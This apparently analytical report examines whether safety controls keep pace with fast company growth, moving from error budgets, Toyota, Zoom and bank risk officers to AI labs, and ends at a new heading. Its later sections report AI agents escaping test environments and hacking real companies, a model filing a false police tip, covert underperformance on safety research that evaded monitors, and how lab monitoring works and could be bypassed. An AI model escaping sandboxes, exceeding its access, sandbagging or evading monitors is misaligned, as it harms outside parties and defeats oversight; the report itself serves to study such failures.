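The length of the freeze depends on the period the budget covers. Suppose a service fails for 50 minutes on the 28th of a 30-day month. Engineers can resume releases after two or three days if the budget resets each calendar month, but they have to wait 30 days if it always covers the previous 30 days. Google Cloud (2018) recommends continuing a freeze until the service is back within its budget and the team is confident it won't exceed it again.

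An error budget scales with the business better than most controls because its target is a percentage. At a target of 99.9%, a service with a million requests a day may fail 1,000 of them, and one with ten million may fail 10,000. The company doesn't need to hire inspectors to maintain this standard. But the number of failures allowed rises with traffic, so a company that wants to limit total harm has to tighten the target as it grows.

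Executives can overrule an error budget, because it is only company policy. In Google's example, the chief technology officer settles disputes. But because the rule is written in advance, an executive who ignores it has to do so openly. Google also presents the freeze as permission to work on reliability rather than as a punishment, which may make engineers less likely to hide failures.

The payments company in the earlier examples could apply the same idea to its compliance team, but it would need to choose the measure carefully. Its software flags 4,000 transfers a day and its analysts clear 2,000, oldest first. If the company stopped opening accounts whenever an alert had waited more than 30 days, the rule would take effect only after about 60 days, when 120,000 alerts were waiting. A limit of 10,000 waiting alerts would take effect on the fifth day. Either rule would also give managers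 a reason to close alerts without reading them, so someone independent would have to check a sample of the closed alerts.

Other companies have adopted similar rules. *Engineering Error Budgets*, from the software company GitLab, describes a response-time target of 99.95% over 28 days. If GitLab checks every five minutes, about four of the 8,064 readings can be bad. Google and these other companies have explained how their rules work, but a comparison of similar services with and without such rules would be stronger evidence.

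Error budgets also work only for failures that show up quickly. Customers notice within minutes when a website is down, but a stolen password or a money launderer's account doesn't use up any of the budget, so a company could meet its reliability target every month while its security got steadily worse.

### Stopping the line at Toyota

Any assembly worker at Toyota can pull a cord to call for help. A team leader comes to look at the problem, and the line stops if they can't solve it before the car reaches the end of that work area. They usually can, so most pulls don't stop the line.

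The practice expands with the company, since every worker in a new factory can pull the cord. A worker who sees a fault can stop the line without a manager's approval. Managers can still discourage this, for example by blaming whoever stopped the line for missed production targets, so the cord depends more on the company's risk culture than an automatic rule does.

Toyota's assembly workers could pull a cord to stop the line throughout the company's expansion in the 2000s, and Toyota still had to recall millions of cars. The recalls are weak evidence against the cord, because a worker can see a badly fitted part, but a pedal that starts to stick after months of use looks normal on the assembly line. The people who later learned of the defect from drivers' complaints had no equivalent of the cord. A company that wants the benefits of this practice would have to extend it to the staff who handle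 complaints and decide on recalls.

### Feature freezes at Zoom and Microsoft

Zoom is the only example here of a company adding a safeguard during hypergrowth. When the pandemic began, new users took up its video calls for work, school and family gatherings. Daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. Strangers broke into meetings, and researchers found that the company had exaggerated how well it encrypted calls.

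On 1 April 2020 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced that the company would add no new features for 90 days and would move its engineers to security and privacy. Zoom strengthened its encryption and turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users. Defaults like these protect each new meeting without any work by Zoom's staff, so they cover more meetings as use grows.

Zoom kept accepting customers during the freeze and usage continued to rise, which is the main difference from N26's cap. Halting new features let Zoom move engineers to security work while demand was still growing, but it would have helped much less at a company that needed people to review customers one by one.

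The freeze left some problems unsolved. Zoom didn't begin offering end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from listening to a call, until October 2020. The following month, US regulators alleged that it had misled users about encryption since at least 2016, long before the surge. Yuan also chose when to start and end the freeze, under heavy public criticism, so it depended on his willingness and wouldn't have restrained a chief executive who opposed it.

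Microsoft had tried something similar in 2002, when it was already large and growing moderately. After a series of damaging attacks on its software, Bill Gates told all staff that when they had to choose between new features and security, "we need to choose security". Microsoft then took about 8,500 Windows engineers off new features for around ten weeks to learn about security and search the existing code for flaws.

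Windows Server 2003 seems to have benefited from the stand-down. By Microsoft's count, it needed 24 important or critical security bulletins in its first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. Attackers and researchers may have searched one product harder than the other, but a drop this large suggests a real improvement. Microsoft also introduced permanent security steps for developers, which mattered because a single stand-down can't catch flaws in code written later.

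### How Microsoft's security weakened again

Two decades later, the US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft had "drifted away" from Gates's principle. Hackers linked to China had broken into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

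The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that lets its holder create convincing login credentials. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It normally replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a large outage and did not finish building a system to replace them automatically. The old key still worked in 2023. A separate error let a key meant for consumer accounts open the accounts of governments and companies.

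Stopping the replacement of keys reduced the risk of another outage, which customers would have noticed immediately, but increased the risk of an intrusion. When an intrusion occurred, Microsoft missed it. The State Department discovered it with a detection rule its own staff had written, using records that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. An error budget would not have prevented the decision to stop replacing keys and might have encouraged it, because an error budget counts outages but not the risk of keeping old keys.

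The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other large cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so running a large cloud service doesn't by itself explain the failure. The board criticised a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management. It recommended that Microsoft consider putting security ahead of new features again until it had made substantial security improvements. The board didn't establish when security began to lose priority, measure how far the decline went, or attribute it to fast growth. Still, the evidence is enough to show that even a very expensive stand-down doesn't permanently change a company's priorities.

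### Risk managers with authority

A freeze requires someone with the power to order it. The best evidence on whether such authority reduces risk comes from American banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was closer to the chief executive's, and if its board's risk committee met often and had experienced members. High pay is a reasonable sign that colleagues take a risk officer seriously, though it doesn't give the officer the right to veto a loan.

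Banks that scored higher before the 2007 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better results and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk is the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days, which is 12 or 13 days in a year of 250.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* found the same pattern over a longer period. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a stronger risk function in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets afterwards. This suggests that powerful risk managers can protect a bank without making it less profitable.

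Banks that are already cautious may appoint stronger risk officers. In an earlier version of the study, covering 2000 to 2008, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time and accounting for its size, profitability and chief executive's pay. The link remained, but other changes at the same time could partly explain it. The same limitation applies to Frame and colleagues' study of growth.

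Setting up formal risk oversight may not be enough to control risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, US law required many banks to have risk committees and chief risk officers. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* notes that banks might comply but treat the requirement as a nuisance. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee and, for most of its expansion, a chief risk officer, but neither had much influence.

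The closest evidence on whether strong risk functions hold up during fast growth is a weak sign in Frame and colleagues' data that growth did less harm at banks with more independent boards. Ellul and Yerramilli didn't test this question. Authority could also plausibly survive growth, because one officer with the power to stop a launch can stop it at a company of any size, whereas a company with ten times as many alerts needs many more analysts to review them. That officer still needs enough staff to know which launches are dangerous.

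### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they work.

| Rank | Safeguard | Does it expand automatically? | Can those who profit from growth overrule it? | Has anyone observed it during growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent risk function | Its authority can, but its staff can't | Less easily if it reports to an independent board | In many banks, but not specifically fast-growing ones |
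| 2 | Growth cap set by a regulator | No, but it limits the extra work | No | At N26, whose customer growth it slowed; Wells Fargo and Boeing weren't growing fast |
| 3 | Feature freeze or stand-down | No, although the resulting software fixes can | Yes | At Zoom during hypergrowth; at Microsoft during moderate growth |
| 4 | Error budget | Yes | Yes, but openly | In regular use at Google and elsewhere, without a published comparison |
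| 5 | Line-stop practice | Yes | Managers can discourage its use | At Toyota during moderate growth |

Independent risk functions rank first because researchers compared many banks, including ones that did badly. Growth caps rank second because official records show their terms and results, but the three cases don't show how much of the effect came from the caps rather than from new managers and outside reviews. Freezes rank above error budgets because Zoom and Microsoft made specific improvements that outsiders could inspect. Error budgets and line-stop practices may well be better for everyday use, since they work continuously rather than only after a scandal.

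The order would be different for a company that is doubling every few months. Zoom's freeze is the only safeguard in the table that anyone has seen operate during growth that fast, and it worked on problems that engineers could fix once for every user. A company whose controls depend on human judgement would learn more from N26, where the regulator had to slow customer growth before the bank could catch up.

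## What has happened to safety teams and controls at growing AI labs

Much of the safety work at AI labs also depends on human judgement. Specialists decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon, whether a test is secure enough to run, and whether a new model is ready for release. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown fast enough to strain this work. They publish little about how well it is keeping up, so outsiders must judge mainly from reorganisations, departures and incidents.

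### How fast Anthropic and OpenAI have grown

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because EconoTimes took them from the company's prospectus, while OpenAI's come from its own announcements and from leaks. Tetley (2026) repeats a March Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, about OpenAI's current and planned staff numbers. 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026) gives three figures for annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's finance chief published the first two, and the third came from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

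| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 940 at the end of 2024, about 5,300 on 30 September 2026 | About 4,500 in March 2026, with a plan for about 8,000 by the end of the year |
| Staff growth as a yearly rate | 2.7 times | 2.1 times, if OpenAI carried out its plan |
| Revenue | $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025, $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 | Annualised: $6 billion in 2024, over $20 billion in 2025, over $40 billion in August 2026 |
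| Revenue growth as a yearly rate | 14 times | About 3 times |

A fast-growing company's annualised revenue is higher than the revenue in its accounts. OpenAI's actual revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to 钛媒体's *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* (2026). Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic were both in hypergrowth by revenue. Anthropic was also in hypergrowth by staff, and OpenAI would be if it met its plan.

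Anthropic's growth has slowed but is still very fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. At that pace, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

By the tenure formula above, an estimated 63% or more of Anthropic's staff at the end of September had been there for less than a year, assuming the staff grew at a steady rate. The true share could be lower if Anthropic did most of its hiring early in the period. At OpenAI, about 44% of the staff at the end of 2026 would have joined since March if the company met its plan and nobody left.

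None of these headcounts separates safety staff from other employees, and no large AI lab appears to publish a regular count of its safety staff. Outsiders therefore can't calculate even a crude ratio of control staff to workload. A count would also need a careful definition of safety work, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests, securing the computers used for testing, and banning abusive customers. The first of these also improves the product.

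钛媒体, citing unspecified industry data, reports that research jobs fell from 23% of OpenAI's recruitment in 2021 to 4.4% in 2024. This is the closest thing to a staffing trend, but it is weak evidence about safety staffing. OpenAI would still have hired more researchers in 2024 if its total recruitment had grown more than about fivefold, and many researchers don't work on safety.

### OpenAI's safety reorganisations

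In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, so he was not a neutral source. But his complaint about computing power is specific and concerns a public promise by OpenAI. It suggests that the team lost out when it competed with product teams for resources. That isn't quite a loss of authority as defined earlier, because the team's job was long-term research rather than approving products.

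The next large change affected people who did check products. In a July 2026 memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. His work had included testing models for dangerous abilities. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

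The risk of this arrangement is that an executive who oversees both the safety staff and the researchers can settle a dispute between them before the chief executive or the board hears of it. For example, the safety staff might want to delay a model for a month while the researchers want to release it. NASA's safety staff were in a somewhat similar position before the Challenger disaster, since they depended for money and authority on the organisation they were checking.

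There is also a reasonable case for merging safety and research teams. Safety staff who work alongside researchers can learn about a new model months before its release, when it is still easy to change. A separate team might be formally more independent but hear about problems too late to do much about them.

An organisation chart can't show which effect was larger. Comparing how many releases the safety staff delayed or changed before and after July 2026 would help, but OpenAI doesn't appear to publish those numbers. OpenAI paused some of its training for safety reasons later in 2026, so somebody there can stop work, but the pause doesn't show whether the safety teams could do so against the wishes of senior executives.

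### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

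Both sides describe separate leaders for different dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people organised this way are still a team.

The answer matters most for dangers that span more than one subject. Suppose one group finds that a model is good at breaking into computers, and another finds that it can run long research projects without supervision. Each group might consider its own result acceptable, but someone has to assess what the model could do with both abilities. A single team would probably do that routinely. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, the task seems to fall to Jain.

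According to Constantin, OpenAI describes the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. Growth may have contributed indirectly, because a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to simplify its structure. Greiner's theory also implies that a company growing this quickly will reorganise often. But OpenAI has now reorganised its safety work several times, and each change can interrupt reviews and leave staff unsure who makes decisions, even if the new structure is sensible.

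### Two accounts of the October dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

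The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a serious incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

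Both accounts could be describing the same messages. An outside investigator needs information that a company would rather keep private, so an employee who helps the investigator can easily come close to breaking a confidentiality rule. The main question is whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly. To answer it, it would help to see the wording of the policies, the messages, and evidence of how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar information for commercial reasons.

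If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an outside check work, which would be a serious failure of risk culture. If OpenAI is right, it enforced an internal control that any lab with valuable secrets needs. In either case, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up, because they must decide what to tell an outsider without knowing exactly what the three did wrong. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already had this effect.

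Neither account attributes the problems to growth. The researchers complain about commercial interests, which can override safety staff at a company of any size. Commercial pressure may also increase when growth is harder to achieve. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a December report that OpenAI wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue rather than on adding users.

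### Experienced people who left or arrived

OpenAI has lost considerable experience in its safety leadership. Heidecke joined in 2021 and had led safety systems since 2024, when he succeeded Lilian Weng. Jain became the third person to lead that work in about two years. She was appointed on an interim basis in July, but by August OpenAI was calling her its head of safety. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) describes the loss of a senior safety executive that month as one of a series of departures.

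Turnover was also high outside OpenAI's safety teams. According to 智东西, the company's first chief revenue officer left in August 2026 after about eight months. Its former chief operating officer announced his departure in the same week. The safety departures may therefore reflect what it is like to work at OpenAI in general as much as how the company treats safety staff.

Chang notes that several former OpenAI employees had already gone to Anthropic, a competitor. Their departure is a loss for OpenAI but not necessarily for the industry, because an experienced safety researcher can do much the same work at another lab. However, knowledge of OpenAI's own systems, such as which test results have been misleading, doesn't transfer.

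Anthropic has the opposite problem, because many of its staff are too new to have had long training. But a high share of newcomers isn't purely bad for safety, as Jacob Coxon's case shows. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced on 9 September 2026 that he had resigned over fears that AI could cause human extinction. He had joined only that year, attracted by the company's reputation for safety. His short time there didn't stop him from objecting, and may have made objecting easier.

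But an employee who resigns publicly to raise a concern gives up their job, and can do so only once. Resigning also doesn't help with problems that require knowledge of a particular company, such as an old test server that nobody has disconnected.

### More work to check at Anthropic

Anthropic's reviewers have far more code to check than before. *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst note from the financial data company PitchBook, reports that Claude merges more than 80% of the company's production code. Engineers were releasing eight times as much code per person each day as in 2021 to 2024. Since there are also many more engineers, total new code must have grown even faster. Claude can also review code, but someone then has to know how often it misses faults.

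In the hiring model described earlier, a control team with a six-month hiring delay could handle about 61% of its work if that work grew as fast as Anthropic's staff, but only 27% if it grew as fast as revenue. A team could therefore grow very quickly and still fall far behind. These figures aren't estimates of Anthropic's real coverage, because the model leaves out software and assumes that managers didn't plan ahead.

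An estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, which is the best public clue about its customer checks. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, using Mowshowitz's figure for the third quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic discovered the violations later, so its checks caught these customers only after it had served them.

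The sum probably overstates the amount of misuse if Anthropic counted everything a customer paid rather than just the part connected with a violation. It would be more useful to know how long Anthropic took to detect each customer's violation and whether that time was getting longer.

Lack of money can't explain any shortage of safety staff at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, and Nolan reports that its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Any shortage must come from the time it takes to recruit and train people, or from a decision to spend the money on something else. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in that half-year and $3.2 billion on staff, according to EconoTimes.

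OpenAI has less room to spend. 钛媒体 puts its 2025 operating loss at $20.9 billion, considerably more than its revenue. In Rasmussen's terms, OpenAI is closer to the boundary of financial failure, so its managers have stronger reasons to look for savings even though revenue is growing fast.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. Chan reports that they used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The agents were trying to get information they needed for a task. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August.

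The reported change to the Preparedness team came weeks after the attack, so it can't have been a cause. As a response, it looks risky because it split up responsibility just after a failure that involved both cybersecurity and control of the agents. But OpenAI may have wanted to make someone clearly responsible for each danger.

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during testing and everyday work inside the company. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

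In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to October coverage in Fortune and The Business Times.

That two-month delay has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have had too few staff to read all the records of Claude's actions. It may never have had a check designed to catch this kind of action, in which case there was no control to weaken. Or someone may have noticed early but been slow to decide whether to tell the police. The delay covers both detection and reporting, so it doesn't show which took longer. More automatic monitoring would help if detection was slow, but a slow decision calls for a rule about who must report what, and by when.

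The incident depended on a model having internet access while nobody was watching closely enough. It didn't require the latest advance in AI, since Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller and older models. That makes it more likely to be an ordinary control failure than an attack that only a very capable model could carry out would be.

### The same fault at Google

Google, a mature company with decades of experience in security, confirmed on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, explains that this happened during a test conducted by an outside firm, Irregular. Because such incidents have happened at Google as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic, fast growth is a less obvious explanation for them.

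In a cybersecurity test, Gemini was told to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. The model had internet access, which Irregular had not intended. Gemini hacked multiple companies, stopping once there were signs that they were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly took no information from them, and attributes the incident to human error.

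Irregular told Sabin that the same security problems had led to similar incidents with other labs' models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all had them. Four companies of very different ages and growth rates had much the same failure, which is good evidence that growth inside a lab wasn't necessary for it. But the labs relied on the same supplier, so the incidents are closer to one failure than to four independent ones.

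Growth could still have played a part at the supplier, Irregular. Many labs need outside testers, few firms can do the work, and demand has presumably risen as labs release more capable models. A mature company can be exposed to the problems of a fast-growing market if it hires the same overstretched contractor as everyone else. Comparing Irregular's workload with its staff numbers would help establish whether this happened.

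An unclear division of responsibility is the better-supported explanation. A person familiar with the matter told Axios, which published Sabin's article, that the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. People at Zeebrugge and in the example of the two engineering teams likewise relied on a safeguard they thought somebody else was providing.

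Drift in norms may also have contributed. The same source said these tests were typically connected to the internet. If earlier tests had run that way without trouble, staff would have had little reason to check the connection again. Showing drift would require records of those earlier tests, but the public accounts describe only the tests that went wrong.

Mistakes also became more dangerous as the models became more capable. A test environment accidentally connected to the internet would have been a minor fault a few years earlier, when the models couldn't have broken into a company. This resembles Rasmussen's moving safety boundary, except that the boundary moved because of the product's abilities rather than the number of customers. A lab would face the same problem each time it trained a better model, even if it added no customers or staff.

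Google was slower than its fast-growing competitors to disclose its incidents. Irregular says it notified the labs in late July. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents over the summer, but Google didn't confirm its incidents until seven or eight weeks after the notice, when The Wall Street Journal had already reported them. A mature company with a large security team therefore doesn't always disclose incidents faster. Google did contact the affected companies, and its security team worked with Irregular on changes to the testing.

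Google isn't a perfect comparison because its AI business has also been expanding quickly inside a slower-growing company. A better test would compare the labs' incidents per agent task. Raw counts are misleading because labs that run more tests, give models more freedom or disclose more will report more incidents.

### Competition as a rival explanation

The State of AI reports that Coxon called Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. His explanation was not that the company had grown too fast. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) similarly argues that the leading companies are racing to build more capable and independent systems while safety measures lag behind.

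Growth and competition are easy to confuse because a lab that is winning customers usually grows, but they have different remedies. If growth overloads a lab's controls, the lab can relieve them by taking on fewer customers or hiring more slowly, whereas if competition is the problem, a lab that slows down alone may lose customers and influence to a less careful one. Competition explains Google's incident at least as well as growth does, since Google is competing with the other AI labs.

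In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will bring in evaluators but won't slow its development by itself, because it thinks a slowdown has to cover the whole industry. This may be correct, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which earns more by continuing. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, the chief executives of several leading labs called for a slowdown in September.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who are organising against their own companies' approach. This suggests that people at these labs raise concerns about risks, but it doesn't show that managers act on them. Silicon Valley Bank's staff and supervisors also identified problems, and the bank still failed.

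Researchers at AI labs probably have more bargaining power than compliance officers at an online bank, because other labs want to hire them. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that many employees had joined for its safety mission, and warned that they might lose morale or leave if they came to think the company wasn't living up to it. This gives executives a commercial reason to listen to them. The effect could weaken as the company grows, if later recruits care more about pay and shares than the early ones.

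### Controls that labs have added

Growth has also coincided with new checks on the labs. OpenAI brought in METR after the Hugging Face incident and later gave outside researchers deep access to its internal systems. The researchers found that OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents was incomplete, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its live safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this.

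The gaps are evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was weak, but OpenAI also let outsiders look for them and publish what they found, which is evidence of a stronger control. Without an earlier review, nobody outside the company can tell whether the gaps were growing. Monitoring of this kind is also new, so it may never have been complete. A second review a year later, by the same people with the same access, would be much better evidence of whether growth was weakening the monitoring.

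Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are also planning a joint body to set safety standards, which they intend to run without government oversight. The body did not yet exist when the report appeared.

Selling shares has forced Anthropic to disclose more. Its prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, which cover the incidents in which its models gained access to real systems. The State of AI points out that a company can be liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus, which isn't true in the same way of a blog post about AI safety. In this respect, growth has given outsiders better evidence, because a much smaller company would have had less reason to go public.

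The share sale also settled how control of Anthropic is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The seven co-founders receive a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This should protect them from outside investors who want faster profits, but it leaves a lot of power with people who run the business.

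Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If employees had roughly equal votes, people who had joined within the past year would hold most of the employee votes. These newer employees might be more or less committed to safety than the founders. Either way, rapid hiring could change who holds part of the power to overrule an independent check like the trust, even if the written rules stay the same.

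## Which safeguards could hold in AI labs

When BaFin limited N26 to 50,000 new customers a month, the bank's staff had fewer people to check. A cap on customers would do much less for an AI lab, because some of its most dangerous work happens before it has a product to sell. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because it was short of computing power, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). This cap was a commercial decision that preserved the service for existing subscribers, but a lab could also use computing power saved this way to train new models faster.

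### How AI labs differ from earlier companies

A bank's compliance officer can often prevent harm by delaying a launch, but at an AI lab this could come months too late, because a model can cause harm while it is still being developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than when outsiders usually test a model. Until recently, outside testers often examined only the final version, shortly before its public release.

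The work that needs checking can also grow faster than any review team can. A lab with spare computers can start thousands more AI agents in a day but needs months to recruit and train a reviewer. In the hiring model described earlier, if agents' activity grew tenfold in a year, a review team with a six-month delay could cover only 32% of that activity.

Labs therefore use models to check other models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and there is some evidence that they are good at it. In 2026, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. They found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that engineers had meant to isolate.

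But a model used for checking may itself be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

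OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* compared how the company's GPT-6 Astra model performed on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as research into making models more capable. Astra didn't disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

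OpenAI associated the drop with Astra's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, so the model wasn't necessarily trying to escape control. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. But a manager who saw only the slow progress might have concluded that safety research was hard. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, so a lab would need to repeat the comparison for each new model.

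Using several AI models as reviewers may add little protection if they share the same weaknesses. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would together miss only 0.1%, but three copies of one model might all miss the same 10%.

### Monitoring that grows with the work

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system. Detectors first inspect a model's internal activity for every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

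OpenAI's monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for this. The automated stages can therefore expand as model activity grows, as long as the company keeps paying for them. But a lab short of computing power would have a strong reason to switch off the monitors, because that would free about a sixth of the computing power that the models and monitors use together.

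The human review stage can't expand as easily, but OpenAI's 30-minute rule handles a staff shortage better than Coinbase's process did. At Coinbase, alerts piled up while customers kept trading. Under OpenAI's rule, an alert that nobody has time to resolve should stop the work, so a staff shortage would delay research instead of leaving it unchecked. Staff who want to avoid delays might still dismiss alerts too readily or make the detectors less sensitive, so the rule needs independent spot checks like those at Coinbase.

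The monitors also depend partly on models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning. The detectors of internal activity provide a partly separate check.

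OpenAI has also monitored less than its priorities suggested. It said in an August post that it had focused its monitoring on work that included its most important reinforcement learning runs, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. METR reported in October that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the outside testers started. By August, OpenAI required monitoring for every such run that involved tools and a model at least as capable as Sol.

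### OpenAI's pauses and who controls them

After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI halted frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and left its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

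These pauses are evidence that a lab can stop important work during hypergrowth, since OpenAI's revenue was growing about threefold a year. Most of them followed an incident. The delay of Astra in August is better evidence of foresight, because OpenAI acted on early signs that the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI released the model about a month later.

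All of these stops depended on OpenAI's own leaders. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but executives can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the executives' decisions. OpenAI has said that this committee can delay a release, but a delay doesn't stop a model from causing harm during training. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

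### A central system for stopping models

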